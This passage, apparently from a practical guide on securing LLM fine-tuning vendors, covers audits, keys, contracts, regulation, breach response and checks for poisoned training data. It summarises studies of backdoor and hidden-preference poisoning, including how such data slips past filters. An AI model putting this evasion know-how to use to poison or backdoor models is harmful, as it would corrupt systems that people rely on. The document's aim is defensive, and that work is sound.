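LiteLLM, whose package attackers used to get into Mercor, had also used Delve for its certifications. It published a notice about the attack on 24 March and six days later announced a move to Vanta, another compliance platform. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, said the company would recertify for SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced, in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, that the new report is ready. The announcement does not name the auditor, but the report should, so customers can request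 it and check the firm.

LiteLLM traced its breach to a compromised security scanner in its release process, according to TechInformed. An honest auditor might well have missed that too, and no public evidence shows that Delve caused the breach.

Mercor has said that it was not a Delve customer. In a proposed class action over Mercor's March breach, the plaintiffs call both Delve and LiteLLM its vendors, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*. Their claim about Delve may reflect only Mercor's link with LiteLLM. Either way, a customer who carefully checked Mercor's own certificates would not have learned who prepared LiteLLM's.

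### Checking the auditor

Accountants were worried about quick SOC 2 reports before the accusations against Delve. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. Companies that sell compliance software now advertise results in weeks or even hours. Most of these companies cannot issue the reports themselves, so they send clients to accounting firms, some of which may sign a very large number of reports.

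The insurer can look up its vendors' auditors, although it can't choose them. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends checking the audit firm's licence, independence and peer review, in which outside accountants inspect its work. It also advises being suspicious of "guaranteed" results. The insurer should ask who introduced the auditor to the vendor and who set the fee, since a software company that sells the examination as part of a package may control both.

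Firms undergo peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers may now take about five files from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests if a firm's deadlines look unreasonable. An engagement copied from a template counts as failing professional standards. A firm that passed its review in early 2026 may not be reviewed under this guidance until 2029.

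The insurer can make a rough version of the same comparison if two bidders send reports from the same auditor. It should expect similar language about the auditor's duties. The risks and tests should differ, because a fine-tuning provider and a data vendor do different work.

### Audits that the customer commissions

The insurer may need its own audit of a tier 1 vendor, or of a tier 2 vendor whose report leaves out the step that matters. It can send its own staff or hire specialists, and choose questions that standard schemes omit.

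A site visit is useful at a fine-tuning provider with its own machines, because the auditors can see who enters the building and ask an engineer to walk through a real job. It is less useful for annotators who work from home. The insurer could instead interview some of them separately, without a manager present, and ask how they write a pair, whether they use a chatbot and what happens when a reviewer rejects their work. People paid by the item may have reasons to hide shortcuts, but it is harder to coach several people to give consistent answers than to write one policy document.

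Log samples work best when the insurer chooses a training job and follows it from the request to the finished adapter. The insurer can compare the provider's log with its own record of the upload time and the data's checksums. A job that started before the upload, or an unexplained restart, would justify more questions.

Penetration tests also need the right scope. Delve's free offer covered web applications and networks, with testers given some inside information. Such a test could find a way into the customer portal without testing the training cluster. Schwenger recommends testers who know language models and can attack the model as well as the systems around it. A good exercise for the insurer would be to give testers an ordinary annotator's account and ask them to try to edit data that a reviewer has already approved.

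The most direct way to test a data vendor's review is to plant bad examples with the agreement of its senior managers but without telling the reviewers. Suppose the insurer writes 40 pairs that favour fictional garages and adds them to batches going to review. If the reviewers flag eight, their detection rate is about 20%.

That sounds poor, but it may be enough to expose the dishonest annotator. Suppose the reviewers read a random 5% of all pairs, which would include about 15 of his 300. If they recognise each bad pair with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance of flagging at least one is

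1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁵ ≈ 96%.

Flagging one pair helps only if someone then checks the rest of that contributor's work, so the insurer should continue the test until it sees how the vendor responds to a flag. A vendor that only deletes the pair would leave almost all of the poisoned data in place. The insurer must also keep an exact list of the pairs it planted and confirm their removal before training, or it could poison its own model.

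Most customers can demand an audit only if the contract gives them the right, and their bargaining power is greatest before they sign. A large customer may get a site visit where a small one could not, but several small customers could share the cost of an auditor. A small customer can also ask the vendor to include the training cluster in its next SOC 2 examination, which would help the vendor's other customers too.

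The cost of an audit depends mostly on people's time. If two auditors each spend two days preparing, three on site and two writing up their findings, the audit takes 14 working days. At an assumed rate of $1,500 a day, that is $21,000 before travel, or 21 cents for each of the insurer's 100,000 pairs. A penetration test would cost extra. For a vendor in tier 3, the insurer could reasonably skip the site visit and spend the money on planted pairs at the data vendor, which need little more than a few days of the insurer's claims staff's time.

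## Access limits, contract terms and legal duties

Audits and certificates describe a vendor's past controls. What the vendor can later read or change depends on the data, keys and permissions the customer gives it. Before signing, the customer should settle these and the contract terms it will need if something goes wrong.

### Sending less data

A thief cannot steal data from a vendor if the customer never sent it. The insurer's annotators need to know what was damaged, what the policy covered and why the insurer paid or refused, but not the claimant's address or policy number. They may also need only 5,000 well-chosen claim files rather than every file from the past ten years.

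Old data should stay in a shared store only if there is a reason to keep it. Deleting shared files after 30 days would have left far less for the thief with Fireworks' key to copy, unless Cursor still needed its 2025 coding sessions for training.

A program can reliably find some secrets, such as international bank account numbers (IBANs), which include two check digits. To test a possible IBAN, the program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A becomes 10, B becomes 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. A valid number leaves a remainder of 1, while a random string has about a 1% chance of doing so. The insurer can use this test to strip account numbers from its claim files with few false alarms. Passwords follow no such rule, and the program may misread numbers in scanned letters. If the files contain 20,000 account numbers and the search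 finds 99% of them, 200 will still reach the vendor.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests replacing sensitive files with synthetic ones based on them, but in the same guidance it prefers real data to generated data because generation can introduce bias. The insurer could show annotators synthetic files as examples and keep cleaned real files for the tasks that need them. Cleaning also reduces the quality of the data. For example, if the insurer removes all dates, the model cannot learn from the pairs to recognise a late claim.

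Sending less limits what anyone can leak, including the vendor itself, but does nothing about the dishonest annotator.

### Narrow, short-lived keys

In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left an access key in a public code repository. The security firm GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned or private models, some apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data.

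A key that expires quickly would have limited the exposure. If a thief copies a key at a random point in its life, the key will keep working for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key. The thieves Wiz tracked in autumn 2026 mostly waited days before using stolen keys heavily, and a one-hour key would have expired by then.

The insurer can also restrict what each key allows. The fine-tuning provider's key should only allow reading from the store of training pairs, and only from the training cluster's network addresses. The data vendor's key should let the vendor add files to a delivery folder but not overwrite earlier ones. Setting this up takes an engineer some time, and a job will occasionally fail because a key expired overnight.

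These limits work best against someone who has copied a key and tries to use it elsewhere. They help much less against an intruder inside the vendor's systems, where software may renew the keys automatically and requests come from the approved network. The thief in the Uber case used valid credentials and data flows. An alarm on download volume may still help, because the provider normally needs to download the 100,000 pairs only once, so a second download would justify a phone call.

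Vendors sometimes also hold a customer's API keys for other suppliers. Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI models, found in May 2026 that hackers had entered one of its cloud accounts and compromised stored keys for AI providers. It told customers the next day and urged them to replace the keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. A customer that gives each vendor a separate key can revoke one without interrupting the other vendors, and a spending limit on each key limits the charges if it is stolen.

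### Training in the customer's own cloud

Some fine-tuning providers may agree to install their software in the customer's cloud account. The provider's engineers then work through temporary logins that the customer approves. The training pairs and the partly trained adapter stay in the customer's storage, so an intruder who reaches the provider through its cloud company, as happened at Fireworks, will not find them in the provider's systems.

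The customer can also block the software's outgoing connections so that it can't send data directly to the provider, though malicious code can still hide secrets in the model, as the experiments on stolen training data showed. The software can also poison the adapter, because it controls the training wherever it runs.

The customer has to rent the machines and employ someone who can run and update them. This is realistic for the insurer, which trains only an adapter, but would have been much harder for Cursor, whose training ran on several clusters around the world. Customers who cannot do this may be able to use confidential computing on the provider's machines instead.

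### Separating data work from testing

A data vendor will find it harder to hide its mistakes if another firm writes the test, but this arrangement requires a second contract and gives one more firm access to confidential material.

The added disclosure risk is easy to estimate. If each vendor has an independent 3% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach among *k* vendors is

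1 − (1 − 0.03)^*k*,

or 3% for one vendor and about 9% for three. The insurer can offset this by giving the test writer a few sample questions instead of the claim files. It should also bar anyone who wrote training pairs from working on the test, because two firms may hire the same freelancers.

A cheaper option is for the insurer's own claims staff to write 300 test cases and not show them to any vendor. At ten minutes a case, this would take 50 hours.

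| Measure | Main cost | Helps against | Little help against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, cleaner files | Staff time, less realistic pairs | Anyone who might copy the data, including the vendor | An annotator who invents bad pairs |
| Narrow, short-lived keys | Setup, jobs that fail when a key expires | Outsiders with a stolen key, careless workers who publish one | An intruder inside the vendor's systems |
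| Training in the customer's cloud | Machines and engineers | Intruders and curious employees at the provider | A provider whose software tampers with the training |
| Separate data and test vendors | A second contract, wider disclosure | A data vendor or employee hiding bad work | Freelancers who work for both firms |

### Terms to put in the contract

Poisoned data often forces a customer to retrain a model instead of patching it, so the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, treats the contract as more realistic protection than cleaning up afterwards. It recommends audit rights, notification deadlines, data integrity warranties and an explicit allocation of liability. The table shows terms the insurer could propose, with illustrative figures.

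| Term | Proposal | Why a vendor may resist |
|---|---|---|
| Subcontractors | Written approval before each firm starts, with the same duties for that firm | It needs to add annotators quickly |
| Breach notice | First notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, then updates every two days | Early reports are often wrong and may alarm other customers |
| Logs and raw annotations | Daily copies to the insurer; originals kept until a year after the model's retirement | Storage costs, and logs that mention other customers |
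| Audit | One visit a year and another after any breach | Staff time and other customers' secrets |
| Forensic help | Preserved evidence, a named investigator, and the affected files within five days | Cost, and findings that could support a lawsuit |
| Proof of deletion | A list of deleted files with dates and checksums, including backups | Backups that mix many customers' data |
| Liability | A higher cap for breaches and tampering | A single incident could bankrupt it |

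#### Breach notices

The event that starts a breach-notification deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. A vendor that must report only confirmed breaches can spend weeks investigating first. According to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026), Fireworks first warned Notion nine days after the date it says it detected its second intrusion. Fireworks may not have known earlier that the intrusion affected Notion, but a duty to report a reasonable suspicion would have required it to tell customers whose data might be on the affected machines.

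Vendors can fairly object to short deadlines for reporting a breach, because the first account may be wrong, as it was in Notion's case. The insurer can make early notice easier by accepting a short initial message and agreeing not to treat it as an admission of fault.

#### Deletion and reuse

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that Notion learned during its investigation that data had remained at Fireworks, which had promised by contract not to keep it. Fireworks' account-wide setting for retaining no data may be part of the explanation. The company's chief executive, Lin Qiao, says in EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) that the setting does not erase batch files a customer has already uploaded. The setting is off by default, and turning it on blocks jobs that need stored files. It is unclear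 whether Notion's transcripts were in such batch files.

The insurer should name the required settings in the contract and check them itself, for example by listing all stored files a week after a trial job. A signed deletion certificate doesn't prove that the files were deleted. A stronger method is to encrypt the stored claim files with a key that the insurer controls and destroys when the job ends. This makes encrypted copies in old backups unreadable, but a readable copy that an employee saved elsewhere would survive.

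Deleting data can also conflict with keeping evidence. The contract should say that the claim files must be deleted within 30 days of delivery, but that the logs and annotations must be kept.

Vendors often ask to pool their customers' data, with names removed, and reuse it. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* notes that many vendors will agree to use it only to improve products the customer already has. The law firm also suggests requiring the vendor to prohibit its model suppliers from training on the data. The insurer should refuse any reuse of its claim files, because deleting the files later would not remove what another model had learned from them.

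#### Suppliers beyond the vendor's control

A vendor that builds on a supplier's model often cannot impose the customer's terms on that supplier. Loeb & Loeb says such vendors may also decline responsibility for the model's errors and its compliance with the law, and that the customer's audit rights often cover only the vendor. As a fallback, the customer can ask the vendor to make good-faith efforts to enforce its own audit rights against the supplier, or to pass on whatever reports the supplier provides. Neither option lets the customer inspect the supplier directly.

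#### Liability and proof

Suppose the fine-tuning contract costs $50,000 and limits the provider's liability to that amount. If tampering forces the insurer to recheck 5,400 claims at $40 each, the cap covers less than a quarter of the $216,000 cost. A separate cap of five times the fee would cover all of it. The contract should also list rechecking, relabelling and retraining as recoverable costs, because many contracts exclude "indirect" losses and the parties may disagree about which losses are indirect.

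A provider with a hundred customers on one cluster has good reason to refuse unlimited liability, because one intrusion could bring a hundred claims at once. The insurer would gain little from unlimited liability if the claims bankrupted the provider, so it should ask what the provider's own insurance covers.

The insurer may also never be able to prove who poisoned its model, or even that anyone did, but it can prove that a log is missing. If the contract makes a missing record a breach in itself and allows the insurer to withhold payment for it, the insurer can enforce that term without finding the backdoor.

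### Duties that bind now

Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required some of these terms when a vendor handles personal data for a customer. The contract must give the customer a say over subcontractors, allow audits, and require the vendor to delete or return the data when the work ends. The vendor must report a breach to the customer without undue delay. Cornelißen points out that the customer then normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator. The GDPR still covers the claim files after the names are removed if someone could identify the claimants.

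Most EU financial firms, including most insurers, must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires contracts for technology services to state where the vendor handles data and on what terms it may subcontract important work. The vendor must help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand. For services that support a critical or important function, the contract must also include broad rights of access and audit, and an exit plan. An insurer covered by DORA can therefore tell a reluctant vendor that it cannot lawfully sign without these terms.

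DORA covers digital services that a vendor provides on an ongoing basis. That would usually include a fine-tuning platform, but a single purchase of training pairs may fall outside it.

#### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment to the Act did not delay these duties.

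A customer can become such a provider by fine-tuning. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission sets an indicative threshold of one third of the computing work used to train the original model. Engineers commonly estimate that work as

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

If the insurer's base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Three passes over 100,000 pairs of 500 tokens each make 150 million tokens, which take about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the original training, so the insurer is far below the threshold.

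Cursor may be well above that threshold, since the compute shares its executive gave for Composer 2 imply that Cursor used about three times as much compute as the base model's original training. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to its own modification, so a company above the threshold has to document its new training data but not the original developer's. If a customer cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the base model, the threshold is a fixed figure, normally a third of 10²³ operations.

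#### US defence contracts

DFARS 252.204-7012 requires US defence contractors that hold certain sensitive information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The clause also applies to subcontractors that handle the information. It protects information on the contractor's systems but does not require a search for poisoned training data.

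Congress addressed AI more directly in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the defence department to prepare a security framework for AI and build it into procurement. The framework must cover risks such as data poisoning and insider threats. Contractors do not have to follow it until the department writes it into its procurement rules or their contracts.

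### Duties that the EU has postponed

The three AI Act articles that deal most directly with vendors and poisoned data apply to high-risk systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

Article 10 requires suitable management of training, validation and test data, including its origin, labelling and cleaning. Article 15(5) requires protection against attacks on the system, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and firms that supply tools, services or components for it. The agreement must give the provider the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

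Article 25 can also shift the main duties to a customer that rebrands or substantially modifies another firm's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

According to Legal 500, the articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are published.

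The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a model that drafts decisions on home and motor claims falls outside it. If the insurer later uses the model to price health policies, it will need the records that Article 10 requires, and reconstructing them then will be much harder than requesting them now. Systems already in service on the relevant date generally stay outside these rules until their design changes significantly, but the insurer cannot realistically plan to avoid such changes forever.

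| Rule | Whom it affects | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Customers and vendors that handle EU personal data | Binding |
| DORA | Most EU financial firms, and their technology vendors through contracts | Binding |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Developers, and customers whose fine-tuning passes the threshold | Binding |
| AI Act transparency duties | Among others, companies that offer a chatbot under their own brand | Binding since 2 August 2026, with a grace period for some marking duties |
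| AI Act Articles 10, 15(5) and 25, listed uses | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, regulated products | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | From 2 August 2028 |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | US defence contractors with certain sensitive information | Binding where the contract includes it |
| Section 1513 framework | Companies that supply AI to the US defence department | Not binding until the department adds it to rules or contracts |

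The transparency duties would affect the insurer if it opened its model to policyholders. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company with its own branded chatbot must tell people they are talking to an AI system. Penningtons Manches Cooper points out that a company outside the EU may also have to comply, because the Act can apply where people in the EU use a system's output.

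### Responding to a vendor's breach

Suppose the insurer has used version 1 of its adapter since February. The fine-tuning provider trains version 2 from 8 to 10 June, and claims handlers start using it on 12 June. On the morning of 21 June, the provider reports that an intruder had been using an engineer's login since 4 June. It does not yet know whether the intruder accessed or changed any training jobs.

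#### Cut the connections

The insurer should withdraw the provider's access at once, before it has a full account of the incident. According to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), Cursor moved all its model requests off Fireworks and cut that firm's access to shared datasets. The insurer's handlers can keep working because it runs the adapter on its own servers. A customer that received only an address for its model would lose the model when it cut the connection, so it needs a second provider or a way to manage without one.

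Stored data needs more care, because deleting it prevents further theft but can also destroy evidence of what the intruder saw or changed. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that the company deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November, two days after the first warning. Before deleting its data, the insurer should use its right to forensic help and have the provider preserve a sealed copy for investigators.

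If the intruder could have read personal data, the insurer should assume that the GDPR's 72-hour notification period began with the provider's message and ends on the morning of 24 June. DORA sets shorter deadlines for major incidents. The firm must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it.

#### Replace the keys

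If the insurer keeps a list of every key it has issued, with each key's purpose and holder, an engineer can replace the provider's keys in an hour instead of searching for them. The insurer also has to look for credentials inside the stolen data, as Cursor's case showed. Infobae reports that Notion revoked access keys it found in affected users' messages, but not until 11 November, nine days after the first warning.

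To do this quickly, the insurer needs to know which files the intruder reached. Notion could identify the affected transcripts only after Fireworks sent it the dataset. After a breach at Mixpanel, a web analytics firm, OpenAI likewise obtained the affected datasets and reviewed them itself. It also removed Mixpanel from its live services and started a review of its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

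#### Freeze the model versions

The provider trained version 2 while the intruder had access, so the insurer takes that version out of service and keeps the file and its checksum as evidence. The insurer also stops accepting deliveries from the provider. Handlers go back to version 1, which they can do only because the insurer kept it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations keep a registry of model versions they have tested and approved, which helps in cases like this.

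Version 1 is safe from this intruder only if the break-in really began on 4 June. Vendors' first accounts can change, as Fireworks' did, so the insurer should ask for login records going back to January, before the provider trained version 1. If the provider kept logs for only 30 days, nobody can check whether the break-in began earlier.

#### Find the last trusted dataset

The insurer has its own copy of the 100,000 pairs, and the provider never had write access to that copy. If its checksum matches the one that the data vendor sent in May, the intruder did not alter it. The insurer can then compare it with the provider's copy. A difference would be strong evidence of tampering, but a match would not rule it out, because someone could have added poisoned pairs for version 2's training run and removed them afterwards.

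If the breach had been at the data vendor, the insurer would need the delivery dates, version history and raw annotations to tell which pairs the vendor approved before the intrusion. If 70,000 pairs predated the intrusion and the vendor's history matched the daily checksums the insurer already had, the insurer could keep those pairs and have another firm replace the remaining 30,000.

#### Retest or retrain

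Testing version 2 for an unknown trigger may take weeks and still be inconclusive. Retraining the adapter takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or around five hours on one modern data-centre chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The insurer should therefore retrain from its own copy of the pairs, on machines the intruder could not reach, and run its acceptance tests again. A customer with a model as large as Composer 2 would face a much harder choice, and might first search the provider's job logs and saved checkpoints for a point from which it could safely resume training.

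The insurer still has to deal with claims that version 2 has already influenced. Handlers received 5,400 drafts from 12 to 20 June, at 600 a day. If the insurer recorded which version produced each draft, it can run version 1 on the same claims and compare the results. If, for example, the two versions disagree about the decision or the amount in 5% of cases, handlers would start with those 270 claims and look first for any garage, lawyer or claimant that appears unusually often.

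| Step | Record or contract term that makes it possible |
|---|---|
| Cut the connections | Early breach notice, an exit plan, preservation of evidence |
| Replace the keys | A register of keys, a list of affected files |
| Freeze the model versions | Saved versions with checksums, login records from before the breach |
| Find the last trusted dataset | The insurer's own copy, daily checksums, raw annotations |
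| Retest or retrain | Saved training settings, acceptance tests, a model version recorded with each draft |

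## Checking delivered data

After the breach, the insurer retrained from its own copy of the 100,000 pairs. That is safe only if the pairs were sound when they arrived, so delivered data needs an acceptance test, a set of checks it must pass before anyone trains on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping outside data on isolated machines until it passes. The test should combine several checks, because Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks from another phase.

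### Checksums and a signed manifest

The vendor should send a signed manifest with a checksum for each item delivered. The insurer verifies the signature, and a program recomputes every checksum from the files received and compares it with the manifest.

OWASP recommends a checksum for each entry in a dataset. These checksums show which entries someone changed, added or left out, while a single checksum for the whole file shows only that something differs. The insurer and the vendor should agree on the file format first, because even a different line ending changes a checksum and causes a false alarm.

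The dishonest annotator's pairs will match, because he wrote them before the vendor made the list. The insurer can start the check earlier by having the annotation firm sign each batch before sending it to the data vendor. Any later change at the data vendor would then cause a mismatch, which the vendor would have to explain.

### Provenance fields

Next, a program checks that the record attached to each pair names the claim file, the writer's and reviewer's codes, the batch, the start and finish times, and any language model used. A separate file can describe the annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of how researchers report on their annotators, offers usable categories, including recruitment, training, language proficiency and expertise.

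Contradictions in the data can be more revealing than empty fields, which are easy to find. If one annotator finishes 40 long answers in ten minutes, or delivers 2,000 pairs when everyone else has written 800, several people may be sharing the account or a program may be writing the answers. A careful forger will avoid such contradictions, so the insurer should also pick 20 pairs and ask to see their original logs. Support for checking provenance and checksums comes more from official guidance than from experiments that measure how much tampering these checks catch.

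### Duplicates

A vendor paid per pair has a reason to deliver the same pair twice with a few words changed. Repeated examples also carry extra weight in training. The program should look for near copies as well as exact ones, and compare requests and answers separately.

An attack by Furukawa and Oprea (2026) in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* shows why the separate comparison matters. They added 100 poisoned records to 5,040 ordinary mathematics problems. Each poisoned record asked for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and gave a sensible question as the answer. Training on these records made the model more likely to repeat questions other people had contributed. In one model with 14 billion weights, the share of training questions an outsider could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. In the insurer's case, a similar attack could expose details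 from claim files.

No single record looked wrong, but the paper's detection figures imply that the 100 records contained only about five different requests, each repeated around 20 times with different answers. A search for repeated request-answer pairs would have missed them. A search for repeated requests would probably have exposed them, although an attacker who expected it could vary the wording of the requests.

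The insurer should set duplicates aside with their annotator codes instead of deleting them, in case they came from one person. It should also search for copies of its own secret test cases, since a match would mean the test had leaked.

### Odd clusters by annotator and batch

If 250 of the 100,000 pairs are poisoned and the dishonest annotator wrote them all, they make up 31% of his 800 pairs. A program can find the garage by listing the names, phrases and decisions that are much more common in one annotator's work than in everyone else's.

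A cluster can have an innocent cause. An annotator who received claims from one small town will keep mentioning the same garages, so the insurer should compare people who worked on similar files. It should also compare batches, because an engineer or intruder who edits a stored file can change the work of many annotators at once. Counting works less well if a supervisor spreads the 250 pairs over ten people's work, where they make up only 3%. It also misses triggers that nobody thought to count, such as an angry tone.

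### What poison filters catch

Automatic filters look for suspicious records without knowing the trigger. A word-frequency filter flags words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. An LLM judge is a language model that classifies each record as suspicious or not. CUBE groups records by how a model represents them internally and removes odd groups. CVDD learns what normal text looks like and flags text that doesn't fit that pattern well.

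*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that measures how each record would change the model's weights during training and flags records whose change is spread over many directions. A clean record mostly changes the weights in a few directions, while a poisoned record spreads the change over more because it trains the model on both the normal task and the hidden behaviour.

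In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test. They told a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers were bland, such as "59°" when asked to convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit. Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference.

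In the table, rates marked "about" are calculations from other figures in the papers.

| Filter | Poison | Poisoned records caught | Clean records flagged | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Made-up trigger word | 100% | 0% | Draganov and colleagues |
| LLM judge | Made-up trigger word | 100% | 6% | Draganov and colleagues |
| GradSentry | Trigger words, a sentence or a style; 10% of the data | 100% | Under about 1% on three datasets, about 8 to 10% on a fourth | Zhao and colleagues |
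| CUBE | Trigger words that act together; 10% of the data | 99 to 100% | About 23 to 48% | Zhao and colleagues |
| CUBE | Trigger words that act together; 1% of the data | 16% | 2% | Liu and colleagues |
| CUBE | Emotional tone; 1% of the data | 0% | 0.02% | Liu and colleagues |
| CVDD, answers only | Sensible questions that cause leaks | 39% | About 1% | Furukawa and Oprea |
| LLM judge | Sensible questions that cause leaks | 4% | About 5% | Furukawa and Oprea |
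| Word frequency | Hidden preference | 4 to 5% | 4% | Draganov and colleagues |
| LLM judge | Hidden preference | 0.1 to 1.2% | 8% | Draganov and colleagues |

Filters catch crude triggers well but miss most poisoned records that look correct. In the rows where an LLM judge caught 4% or less, it flagged clean records at least as often as poisoned ones, so deleting records at random would have worked as well. Even a judge that was told the exact attack and the chosen subject caught at most 5.8% of the hidden-preference records. Draganov and colleagues also had another model paraphrase every answer, which weakened the effect but didn't reliably remove it. GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 80% of tests after training on the original answers and in 60% after training on the paraphrased ones.

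CUBE's results suggest that a filter's advertised detection rate may not hold on another dataset. It caught nearly all the poison when 10% of the data was poisoned, but very little at 1%. The tasks also differed, but the share matters because clustering needs enough poisoned records to form a group. GradSentry caught all the poison even at 1%, the lowest share tested, though at shares up to 5%, roughly 30% of the records it flagged were clean. All the poison in its tests taught the model to add a malicious link, which is very different from the insurer's problem of an over-generous garage bill. GradSentry is still worth running because, at 20 to 50 milliseconds a record, it would take only between half an hour and an hour and a half on the insurer's data.

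Other filters rely on poisoned examples looking unusual. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests two such filters on poisoned training data of the kind an attacker might offer to raise a model's benchmark scores. One flags text that a language model finds unpredictable, and the other flags answers that a partly trained model still gets wrong. Both found few poisoned examples at a 5% false-alarm rate, because the poisoned data looked more normal than the clean data. The wrong-answer filter scored between 0 and 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reversing this filter would have separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly, but a customer would have to know in advance to do that.

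In the main experiments on the hidden-preference attack, the whole dataset was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number. An annotator with less than 1% of the pairs is therefore unlikely to carry out the attack, but a vendor that writes the entire dataset with its own model could.

Filters are more useful for choosing what to read than for deciding what to delete. If CVDD's rates carried over to the insurer's delivery, the filter would flag about 98 of the 250 poisoned pairs and 1,300 clean ones. Deleting them all would leave about 150 poisoned pairs, more than it takes to plant some backdoors. Reading them would find poisoned pairs much faster than reading at random, because one flagged pair in 14 would be poisoned, compared with one in 400 overall. CVDD's rates are probably optimistic, because Furukawa and Oprea set the filter to flag 2%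 of records, knowing that about 2% were poisoned.

### Questions with known answers

The next check requires the annotation firm's help before delivery. The insurer's claims staff write questions whose answers they know, and the firm mixes these into the ordinary work without marking them.

Suppose each annotator receives 20 such questions and must get at least 17 right. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 98% chance of passing, and someone who is right only 70% of the time has an 11% chance. About two of 125 careful annotators would fail through bad luck, so a failure should lead to a closer look before any penalty.

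The questions identify people who are careless or don't know the subject. They are weak against the dishonest annotator, who lies about only one garage. People who answer with a chatbot may also pass. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI-written responses passed standard quality checks. In the paper's own survey of researchers, 31 had taken precautions and still saw AI-written answers. Of those, 19 had used attention checks, which are simple questions that test whether someone is reading. Only researchers who had seen AI-written answers were asked about precautions, so the survey can't show how often the checks succeed.

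### Relabelling by a second vendor

A second vendor can repeat part of the work without seeing the first vendor's results. For preference labels, it ranks the same pairs of answers. For the insurer's data, it reads the same claims and decides whether to pay each one and how much.

Suppose the second vendor relabels 16 pairs from each of the 125 annotators, 2,000 in all, and honest people disagree on 10% of claims. An honest annotator would average one or two disagreements and would reach six about once in 300 cases. If the second vendor always rejects the brother's inflated bills, the dishonest annotator would average about six disagreements and have a 61% chance of reaching six. The insurer has to look at the results person by person, because his five or so bad pairs would be hard to notice among about 200 honest disagreements across the whole sample.

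Annotators can disagree because a text is ambiguous, so disagreement alone does not prove tampering. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from earlier research and disagreed more on those that other people or language models also found ambiguous. The insurer should therefore compare annotators on claims of similar difficulty.

A normal agreement score also doesn't show that a person did the work, because the same study found that agreement between language models and people closely followed agreement among people. Both vendors may also agree on the same mistake if their staff use the same chatbot or they hire the same freelancers.

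### Reading a sample

The insurer's own claims staff should also read some of the pairs. If a share *p* of the records is poisoned and the reviewer recognises a poisoned record with probability *r*, a random sample of *n* records reveals at least one with probability of about

1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)^*n*.

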